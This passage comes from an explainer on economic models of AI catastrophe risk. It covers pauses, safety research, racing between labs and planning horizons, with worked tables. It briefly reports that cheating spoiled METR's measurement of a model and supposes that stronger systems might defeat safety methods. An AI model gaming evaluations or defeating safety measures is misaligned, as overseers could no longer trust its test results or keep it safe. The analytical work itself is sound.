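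Slowing AI alone lowers total risk only if it avoids more danger from AI than the state hazard from other sources adds in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes this comparison, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the other sources. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, so delaying superintelligence by a year adds about 0.001 percentage points of risk. All natural risks together add about a tenth of that. The paper's guess is that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to work on safety. That is a thousand times the nuclear figure, so even if the guess were a hundred times too high, delay would still avoid more risk than it adds.

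The comparison is closer for other new technologies. In the paper, synthetic biology and nanotechnology are larger dangers than nuclear war, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might protect people against both. Delaying AI would postpone that protection, which might help only if it arrives before those technologies mature.

### Safety that keeps its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own result. They let the hazard be A·x, where x now stands for safety policies and tools that improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. They set x = (1 + t)^(−2), so the hazard at any given technology level falls each year, and let technology grow as A = (1 + t)^k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2), which has a finite total over all time if k is below 1 and an infinite total if k is 1 or more. Raising k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes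 certain a catastrophe that might otherwise never have happened.

With the hazard scaled down to a tenth and t measured in years, H approaches 0.2 when k is 0.5, and the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs is 18 percent. When k is 1.5, the probability reaches 83 percent after 99 years and keeps rising towards 100 percent. Technology passes through the same levels on both paths, but on the faster path it reaches them before the safety measures that would have made them tolerable are in place.

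Some protections against AI catastrophe, such as laws and treaties, take time to put in place and probably don't arrive sooner just because AI capability increases. The steadily rising threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model represents this kind of safety, and a leading firm can advance faster than the threshold rises. The argument for acceleration cannot apply in that case, because the hazard depends on the date as well as on capability.

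In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety responds to technology immediately, because the planner adjusts x as soon as A changes. Real AI safety lies between the two cases. Better models can help with safety research, but people still have to check the results and agree on what to do.

### When haste adds danger

The definition of step hazard assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what happens without this assumption. They make the monthly danger from advancing proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly danger and halves the number of months, so the total danger stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger, so the total doubles. That would be realistic if experiments were riskier when done at the same time, for instance because nobody could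 use the results of one to make the next one safer.

When there is also a state hazard, there can be a safest speed. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a year and the danger from advancing is 0.04v² a year, where v is the number of units gained per year. The cumulative hazard over the time it takes to gain one unit is then 0.01/v + 0.04v.

| Speed (units a year) | From holding | From advancing | Cumulative hazard per unit |
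|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

According to the abstract of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the safest growth rate is "typically positive" and may easily be high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are comparing growth with permanent stagnation, in which existing dangers continue forever. The safest rate can be positive and still be lower than the present one. For example, the developer in the table who gains one unit a year would reduce the danger by slowing to half that speed.

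Readers can easily miss this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the new version, told executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and that they should outrun it. Yet it also quoted a passage explaining that the safest growth rate can be finite, so progress can be too fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against using their work to oppose regulation of risky technology. In their model, growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

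Faster progress can be less dangerous when a planner responds well to it, because it prompts more spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can then lower the total danger even when ζ is somewhat above 1. They caution that this relies partly on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. By contrast, every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

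### A tipping point at an unknown level

Step hazard can also arise from ignorance. Suppose catastrophe happens as soon as capability reaches a certain level, and nobody knows what that level is. A modeller can describe the uncertainty with a probability density g(F), which is high where the tipping point seems likely to be. If development has reached F safely, the tipping point must be higher. Let R(F) be the probability, judged before development began, that it lies above F. The chance of hitting it in the next small gain dF is then g(F)·dF/R(F). Dividing by the time the gain takes produces the hazard rate:

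λ = [g(F)/R(F)]·dF/dt

This is pure step hazard, with k(F) equal to g(F)/R(F) and h(F) equal to zero.

Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and development has reached 4 safely. Six units remain and each is equally likely to contain the tipping point, so advancing one more unit carries a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe. That chance is the same whether the advance takes a month or a decade, and pausing at 4 carries no danger, however long the pause lasts.

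The chance that the next unit of development reaches the tipping point grows as development continues. It was 1 in 10 for the first unit, and it will be 1 in 2 for the ninth and certain for the tenth, if development gets that far. The chance rises this steeply because a tipping point is assumed to exist somewhere below 10. If there is only an even chance that one exists, the fifth unit carries a 1 in 16 chance and the tenth a 1 in 11 chance. The choice of density therefore matters as much here as the shape of the hazard curve does in other models, and it is equally a matter of judgment.

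Different decisions are needed when development has already crossed a known threshold. In the earlier worked example, the threshold is 2 and the yearly hazard rises by 0.02 with each unit above it, so at index 4 the hazard is 0.04 a year. Pausing there for five years carries an 18 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 36 percent for continuing to advance at one unit a year. Because the hazard continues during the pause, an indefinite pause would be certain to end in catastrophe.

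| Decision at level 4 | Tipping point at an unknown higher level | Known threshold at 2, already crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for five years | No danger | 18% probability of catastrophe |
| Go from 4 to 5 at half speed | 1 in 6, as at full speed | Twice the cumulative hazard of full speed |
| Withdraw systems and return to level 2 | No benefit, since level 4 is safe | Hazard falls to zero |

A developer who expects a tipping point should therefore care most about how far to go. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, who compares each advance to a round of Russian roulette. In his model, the speed of advance doesn't affect the total danger, but stopping permanently at some level can be best. By contrast, a developer who has crossed a known threshold is still exposed after stopping, and has to withdraw the dangerous systems or make them safer.

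When the tipping point is unknown, the safety of a pause also depends on catastrophe following as soon as that point is crossed. Suppose instead that catastrophe comes a year later, with no warning and no way to prevent it, and that development has been advancing one unit a year. A developer who has just reached 4 knows only that the tipping point was not below 3. It could lie in any of the seven units above 3, and the developer has already passed through one of them, so there is a 1 in 7 chance that catastrophe is on its way. Pausing for a year cannot remove that chance, but if the year passes without disaster, the developer learns that level 4 was safe.

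## How safety progress enters the hazard

During a pause, safety researchers keep working, so the same AI system may be less dangerous at the end than at the start. How much less depends on whether the model treats safety work as raising the capability level at which danger begins or as reducing the danger at every level. This choice also affects how long a pause should last and whether competing firms have any reason to slow down.

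### A rising threshold or a shrinking hazard

Fudenberg and Koh let the capability threshold rise. A firm developing at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time, say a year, while the threshold rises by g units a year, with g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm is D units above the threshold and stops, the threshold catches up after D/g years, and the hazard is then zero. With g at 0.5, a firm one unit above the threshold waits two years, after which it can advance at half speed forever while the hazard stays at zero.

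In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan multiplies every hazard by e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at every capability level, including levels nobody has reached. In Gan's scenario, a lab that spends its usual 5 percent of computing power on safety research adds 0.086 to S each month. The hazard at any given capability level then falls by 8.3 percent a month and halves in eight months, but it never reaches zero, however long a pause lasts.

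The table shows a pause that starts with a hazard of 0.02 a month. In the two threshold versions, the threshold takes 24 months to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Rising threshold, linear hazard | Rising threshold, jump | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 12 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0071 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of catastrophe if the pause never ends | 21% | 38% | 21% |

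The pause itself is about equally dangerous under the linear threshold and the safety-knowledge version, but the two differ once development resumes. A firm at the threshold can advance as fast as the threshold rises at no risk. Under Gan's formula, every stronger system has its own hazard, and a developer can keep the total from rising only if the hazard before protection grows by no more than about 9 percent a month. In the jump version, a pause lowers the hazard only if the firm completes it, so a firm that gives up after 23 months faces the same hazard as on the first day.

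Both versions rest on untested assumptions. The hazard can reach exactly zero only if protection works completely. In the safety-knowledge version, the danger of an endless pause stays limited only if researchers keep learning at the same rate from a system that no longer changes. If they ran out of things to learn, the hazard would level off above zero, and an endless pause would eventually end in catastrophe.

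The two representations are closer than they look. If the hazard is exponential in capability, then

be^(kC) · e^(−S) = be^(k(C − S/k))

so safety knowledge acts like a safety level, S/k, from which the modeller measures capability. The hazard again depends on the gap between capability and safety, but an exponential never reaches zero.

The two models also differ in what developers control. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, while Gan's labs learn faster if they give safety research more computing power. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Devoting all computing power to safety, 20 times the usual share, therefore speeds up learning only 2.74-fold and halves the hazard in 2.9 months. If a paused lab instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, halving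 the hazard takes 16 months.

### When a month of waiting pays

Suppose a brief pause delays a lab's path but doesn't otherwise change it. Let w be the monthly hazard of holding the lab's current system, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and m the monthly increase in S during the pause.

A pause of δ months adds about wδ to the cumulative hazard. It also adds mδ to safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−mδ). For a short pause this is about 1 − mδ, so the pause removes about mδA. Waiting therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe when

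mA > w

Gan credits this condition to Damon Binder (2021) and Nick Bostrom (2026). Gan's version lets m depend on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause.

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A one-month pause removes 8.3 percent of A, or 0.114, and adds about 0.002. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.274, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent.

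The month of waiting removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds, so the two would still be about equal if safety research were a fiftieth as productive and the other numbers stayed the same. A modeller who thought the 75 percent far too high could scale every hazard down without changing the ratio. But the ratio depends on Gan's assumption that the danger comes late. If holding a system were equally dangerous in every month and advancing added no danger, waiting would reduce the total hazard only while more than about 11.6 months of danger remained.

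On Gan's path, waiting stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. The remaining hazard is then about 0.93 by Gan's formulas, two thirds of the original total, but a month of research now reduces it by less than the loss from holding the system, which is about 0.08 a month. Moving the lab's capability computing power into safety research delays this date to month 16.7, while giving it all to customers brings the date forward to month 14.8.

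The effect of a full year's pause is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan chose the 8.3 percent so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent, a target taken from the AI Futures Project.

The condition also assumes that the lab resumes at its old pace. In practice, its stock of computing power might keep growing during the pause, and it would then resume faster. Gan works out this case assuming that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard but removes 0.201, because the lab spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, whereas a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The reduction would shrink or disappear if moving faster added danger, since the lab would be rushing through the most dangerous levels.

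### Whether knowledge carries over

Under the formula e^(−S), safety knowledge gained from today's system protects people just as well from a far stronger system. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the safety-knowledge model. Gan tests it by letting knowledge lose value as capability advances, so that only half survives the whole takeoff period. In a second variation, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, since stronger models may help with it.

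The next table shows a 12-month pause in which the lab moves the computing power it uses for capability research into safety research. Gan rescales the hazards so that the probability without a pause is always 75 percent.

| Safety productivity at the end | Knowledge that survives | Probability if the pause starts at once | Best starting month | Probability at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
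| Unchanged | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge doubles the risk that remains after the pause, but the pause is still worthwhile. Waiting until month 9 helps only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is three points.

A one-month pause at the start adds 0.00235 to the hazard and, if all the new knowledge carries over, removes about 0.119 (0.086 times 1.386). Under the earlier condition, the pause therefore breaks even if about 2 percent of that knowledge, averaged over the hazard ahead, still works when the danger comes.

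A harsher test than gradual fading is to assume that everything learned during a pause at the start stops working at the midpoint of the capability index, perhaps because stronger systems can recognise and defeat the methods. Three quarters of Gan's danger lies beyond the midpoint, so the pause could remove at most a quarter of the 1.386 total. However long the pause lasted, the probability of catastrophe could not fall below about 65 percent.

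No measurements show which case is realistic. Gan counts testing as part of safety research, and tests can lose value, as when cheating spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gan also cites Amodei's argument that current models help safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

The rising threshold rests on a similar assumption, that a year of safety work always raises it by g units, whether systems are weak or very strong. If stronger systems were harder to secure, the threshold would rise more slowly over time, and firms following it would have to slow down too.

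### Two firms and a rising threshold

These calculations assume the developer has no competitors. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two competing firms would hold back for the sake of their own profits.

Each firm sees the other's capability and can choose any speed from zero to full speed at any time. Its profit at each moment is e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises this profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

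Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, a firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but it then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, unless the threshold is too far behind. If two pacing firms are level with each other at the threshold, they advance at speed g. If they are level above it, they pause until it reaches them, unless the wait would be so long that they do better by racing.

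The comparison is simplest when the hazard jumps to a constant λ₀ above the threshold. Two level firms start exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard takes away their future at rate λ₀. Per unit of current profit, the two plans are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

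racing: 1/(r + λ₀ − (α − β))

The discount rate cancels from the comparison, and pacing is worth at least as much as not pacing when λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The left side is the hazard the firms avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, so that profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race and by 2 percent when both pace. The cutoff is then 2 percent a year. Both firms do better by racing if the hazard is 1 percent a year and by pacing if it is 3 percent. Nobody has measured the hazard of frontier AI, and choosing between these cases would require an estimate precise enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent.

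The other inputs are no better established. The cutoff falls to 1 percent if g is 0.75 and rises to 3 percent if g is 0.25. If racing firms doubled their profits every year, α − β would be 0.69 and the cutoff would rise to 0.35 a year, equivalent to a 29 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. The model also requires r to exceed α − β, so these firms would have to discount future profits at a rate above 69 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about harm to anyone else.

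Even when both firms would be better off pacing, they may not do it. What a firm gains by slowing down depends on its rival. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, and find three regions. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, the boundaries are 2 and 5 percent a year:

- Below 2 percent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not. Even against a rival that paces, a firm does better by racing.
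- From 2 to 5 percent, both strategies are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects its rival to pace and races if it expects its rival to race.
- Above 5 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The upper boundary, (1 − g)α, comes from the case of a firm that leads a rival who never slows down. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a short time, it avoids the hazard λ₀ during that time but gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. Its rival's progress is the same either way. When λ₀ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader is better off slowing down even without any cooperation.

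In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader considers slowing down until its rival, which always races, catches up. Slowing down would yield 0.3396 per unit of current profit and racing immediately would yield 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

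When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ₀ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The formulas for the boundaries otherwise stay the same. But under a linear hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a racing firm then never gets far above the threshold.

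### Hidden progress

In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capability stays hidden from its rival until the firm deploys it L years later. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L units before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

The table applies their formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

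| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 2.1% a year | 5 months |
| 2.5% a year | 2.2 years |
| 3% a year | 4.8 years |
| 6% a year | Pacing can last at any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is just above the lower boundary, where pacing is only slightly better than racing and a small secret lead can tempt a firm to race. In this extension, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so a high hazard makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

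### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race.

Two rivals, which could be countries or companies, are each deciding whether to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe, and the first mover wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival M. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

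first mover: qV − (1 − q)M − I

second mover: −(1 − q)M

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever qV exceeds I, no matter how large M is.

With q = 0.8, I = 1, a catastrophe loss of M = 20 and a prize of V = 4, the first mover expects to lose 1.8 and the second mover 4. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The same happens for any prize between 1.25 and 6.25, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". Raising M to 200 raises the upper limit to 51.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

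The algebra is correct, but it depends on a rival deploying an equally safe system at the same moment if the first developer holds back. If waiting instead led the rival to deploy later, after more safety research, with a 0.85 probability of safety, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 3 when M is 20, and going first would still be better. When M is 200, the expected loss would be 37.8 from going first and 30 from waiting. The catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the comparison, and it would deter deployment once M exceeded 44. This case is easy to imagine because safety improves with research time in Tan's model.

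In another version of the model, the race gets worse because each rival thinks its own system is safer. A player that rates the safety of its own system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 sees going first as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and a larger M makes it more eager to deploy. Tan points out that the people most worried about the danger could then be the most eager to deploy quickly.

If the second mover received a quarter of the prize, the lowest prize worth racing for would double to 2.5. If the two players shared it equally, neither would have a reason to go first. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning after one falls behind, and they can change speed and respond to each other, whereas Tan's players make a single irreversible choice in a race that is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation could be stable, which Tan attributes to their studying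 rivals who had not yet started to race.

The two results agree when Fudenberg and Koh's firms are equally capable and one of them always races. The other firm cannot change the hazard by slowing down, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. The danger therefore does not affect its decision, just as in Tan's model. The main disagreement is over whether a rival would respond to restraint, and neither paper has evidence on how actual companies or governments behave.

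### Counting a third of the danger

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* falls between these two positions. In its model, several labs develop their own systems, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. A lab that slows down makes its own system safer, so the hazard doesn't cancel out. But the other labs carry on, so with three labs, one lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove.

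Gan compares this with what the lab loses from a month of delay. It loses 0.25 percent of the value of its profits because they arrive later, and another 2.5 percent because rivals gain ground and reduce its odds of winning a commercial prize for leadership. The total loss is 2.75 percent, or 0.0275. A third of the industry-wide hazard reduction must at least equal that loss, so the lab accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. (The resemblance to the 8.3 percent monthly gain from safety research is a coincidence.) Under a common rule, all the labs are delayed equally and their odds don't change, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

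| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate decisions, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the gap between racing and the common rule seems to come from the commercial prize. However, Gan fitted the strength of that competition to the assumed 50 percent share, and the prize's contribution also depends on which cause the modeller removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it when the labs already count all the danger they create closes only 39 percent. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent probability at full speed, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

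A lab acting alone lowers the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent.

Better safety research has opposite effects on competition in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a faster-rising threshold lets firms grow faster without danger, so they give up less by pacing and are more willing to pace. In Gan's model, delay removes less danger when safety research is more productive, so labs speed up. A 25 percent gain in the productivity of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. But labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. If safety research achieved nothing,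 delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

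## What a limited planning horizon leaves out

Gan's 75 percent covers only the takeoff period, and the 47 percent in the worked example covers only ten years. Each figure depends on its planning horizon, the date after which the modeller stops counting risk. Moving that date can change a probability as much as changing the hazard rate, and can also change which policy looks safer.

### Why the count has to end

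Catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard always stays above some positive level. In the worked example, the hazard keeps rising, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent by year 10, 96 percent by year 20 and 99.96 percent by year 30. Over all time it is 100 percent, so any lower figure results from choosing a stopping date.

Without an end date, a model can give a probability of catastrophe below 1 only if the hazard falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it does. Their survival probability is the chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe over the whole future, and it excludes natural disasters. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over a thousand years would be only about 0.1 percent, but extinction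 would eventually be certain if the rate never fell.

### Risk removed and risk moved

Suppose a policy holds capability back for two years, so that it crosses the threshold in year 4 instead of year 2. Capability and the hazard then rise as they would have without the policy, but two years later.

| Counting stops at | No delay | Two-year delay | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
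| Year 10 | 47% | 30% | 17 points |
| Year 20 | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

The delay removes almost nine tenths of the cumulative risk through year 5, but about 4 percent of the cumulative risk through year 20. The reduction in percentage points is largest with a horizon of about 10 years, so choosing 10 years because it is a round number would also make delay look most favourable by that measure.

All three rows are correct, but the policy has made no system safer. The delayed path has the same cumulative hazard at year 10 as the original path had at year 8. The apparent reduction in risk therefore comes from moving the original path's hazard for years 8 to 10 past the year-10 cut-off.

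A modeller can separate the risk that a delay removes from the risk it only postpones by following both paths to the same capability level instead of the same date. The original path reaches level 10 in year 10, and the delayed path reaches it in year 12. The last row of the next table assumes that safety researchers use the two extra years to halve the hazard at every level.

| | Cumulative hazard by year 10 | Added in years 10 to 12 | Total up to level 10 |
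|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.64 | – | 0.64 |
| Delay, no safety progress | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Delay, hazard halved | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

With no safety progress, the delay appears to reduce risk by 0.28 by year 10, but that reduction disappears by year 12. If safety progress halves the hazard, the apparent reduction is 0.46, of which 0.32 is permanent and 0.14 is risk that has only been postponed.

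Postponing a catastrophe still has value. In the worked example, the delay raises the average time until catastrophe from 10.9 to 12.9 years, so everyone gains two years. That is a good reason to delay, but it doesn't mean the catastrophe is less likely ever to happen.

### How an early cut-off reverses a verdict

In a different example, humanity can get past the danger. Capability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year, and the hazard is 0.1 a year between levels 1 and 3 and zero at all other levels. At this speed, the dangerous period lasts from year 1 to year 3. At double the speed, it lasts from year 0.5 to year 1.5.

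| Counting stops at | Cumulative hazard, normal speed | Cumulative hazard, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Month 18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Month 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Month 36 or later | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Two modellers who agree on every hazard rate can reach opposite conclusions about acceleration if they stop counting risk at different times. Doubling the speed doubles the danger over the first 18 months, but lowers the probability of catastrophe over the whole period from 18 percent to 10 percent. The whole-period result is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration, and it depends on their assumption that all the danger comes from holding a capability.

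Slowing down, by contrast, can look safer than it is when the planning horizon is short. At half speed, the dangerous period lasts from year 2 to year 6 and carries a cumulative hazard of 0.4, twice the total at normal speed. But if the horizon ends between years 1 and 4, half speed appears safer than normal speed.

A cut-off that moves forward each year also leaves something out. Suppose the threshold is at level 8, which capability will reach in year 8, and the hazard then rises by 0.02 a year, as before. A planner looks five years ahead and updates the plan every year.

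| Plan made in | Years covered | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 3 to 8 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 4 to 9 | 1% |
| Year 6 | 6 to 11 | 9% |
| Year 8 | 8 to 13 | 22% |

Each plan is accurate for its own five years, and the planner sees no danger until year 4. If the only effective protection took six years to build, it would always be finished after the plan's last year. The planner would therefore see the work required but no benefit whenever they considered it, even in year 8, when the danger had begun. For the protection to be ready by the threshold, work would have had to start in year 2, when the plan still showed zero risk.

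### Danger after the takeoff period

Gan stops counting risk at the end of the takeoff period to match the 75 percent target, which implies that the danger ends there too. Gan suggests that it does because an AI that dominates top experts and is still under control can help make its successors safe.

That may well reduce the danger, but the baseline requires the danger to disappear at once. The state hazard is 0.60 a month just before the end, and the system that causes it still exists the next day.

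In an appendix, Gan lets this state hazard continue and fall as safety knowledge accumulates. If it falls at the usual 8.3 percent a month, the remaining hazard totals about 6.9 (0.60 divided by 0.086). Adding this to the 1.386 from the takeoff period would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

Gan avoids that result by scaling all the hazards down so that the total probability stays at 75 percent. Only a sixth of the cumulative hazard then falls within the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe during that period drops to about 21 percent. The same 75 percent total can therefore describe a danger that ends within 18 months or one that mostly comes later.

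The choice also affects how policies compare. The table gives the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, for five rules that Gan considers. Gan adjusts each rule so that the longest delay it causes to any capability level is 12 months, except the third, which causes no delay.

| Rule | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter of the hazard comes later | State hazard continues in full |
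|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Risk ceiling on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Computing power moved from customers to safety research | 29.1 | 30.2 | 32.9 |
| AI research restricted to older models | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 12.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The risk ceiling ranks fourth of the five if the danger ends with the takeoff period, but nearly matches the best if state hazard continues. A ceiling slows the lab mainly in the last, most dangerous months. Safety knowledge gained that late can reduce little of the total risk if the risk is counted only until takeoff ends, but it protects people for years if the danger continues.

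The last date at which a pause is worthwhile also changes from the baseline's month 15.9. If state hazard continues in full, new safety knowledge has more danger left to reduce, and Gan's formulas imply that a pause is worthwhile until the end of the takeoff period. A regulator deciding whether to pause in month 17 would need to know which version is true, but the 75 percent target can't determine this because it is consistent with both.

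### Rivals and terms of office

Gan also uses a date set by competition. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan therefore limits the delay of each capability level to 12 months.

This limits how long the leader can wait, but it would be a poor reason to stop counting danger. Suppose the leader halts for good at the start of the takeoff period. A year later its rival reaches the same point, then runs through the period at full speed with no better safety. The leader's year of waiting adds a hazard of less than 0.03, so a count that ended when the rival caught up would show almost no risk, even though the rival's run would have a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan leaves the rival's behaviour out of the model, so the totals don't include the hazard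 from the rival's run.

Terms of office create a similar temptation. In the worked example, an official serving the first four years faces a 4 percent probability of catastrophe during the term. A two-year delay reduces that probability to zero, even if nobody does any safety work, and leaves the danger to the official's successor.

The planning horizon also changes how large a policy's losses appear. Gan considers a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then follows its normal development schedule, 7.5 months late. Customers lose 52 percent of the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1 percent over five. Under a stricter version, with a full year of learning and no service to customers until month 30, they lose all of the value over two years and 13 percent over five. The percentages fall because services become much better and more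 plentiful over time. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. A government facing an election in two years and one planning for five could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same policy is ruinous or a minor loss.

### Discounting as a random end date

Economists usually discount future outcomes instead of using a sharp cut-off. At a discount rate of r a year, they multiply the value of an outcome in year t by e^(−rt), so later outcomes get less weight, but the weight never reaches zero.

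Discounting at a rate r gives events the same weights, on average, as counting everything in full until a random end date that arrives at a constant hazard rate r, independently of everything else. The probability that counting is still going on in year t is e^(−rt), so an event in that year contributes e^(−rt) times its full value on average. At 3 percent a year, the end date comes after 33 years on average and has an even chance of coming within 23.

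Discounting at rate r can be treated as a random date after which outcomes no longer count. If a constant hazard λ lasts forever, catastrophe comes before that date with probability λ/(λ + r). At a hazard of 1 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the probability is 25 percent. Catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually, and the other 75 percent is the probability that it happens after the random end date.

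Discounting at ordinary rates gives much less erratic results than a short cut-off. In the example with danger between levels 1 and 3, a planner who discounts at 3 percent gets a 17 percent probability of catastrophe at normal speed and 9 percent at double speed, so double speed is safer, as in the full count. This verdict reverses only if the discount rate exceeds about 73 percent a year, which is equivalent to an average end date less than 17 months away. The planner who sees no danger in year 0 because the threshold is eight years away would see a 61 percent probability of catastrophe before the random end date if they discounted at 3 percent instead.

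A discount rate still needs a justification. One possible reason to discount later benefits is that people may not live to enjoy them, but a modeller who already includes a hazard of death would then count the same deaths twice. Another is pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the best-known recent argument for a horizon tied to particular people. He adopts a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people and gives no weight to future generations. His calculation has no end date, but it covers only the lifetimes of those existing people.

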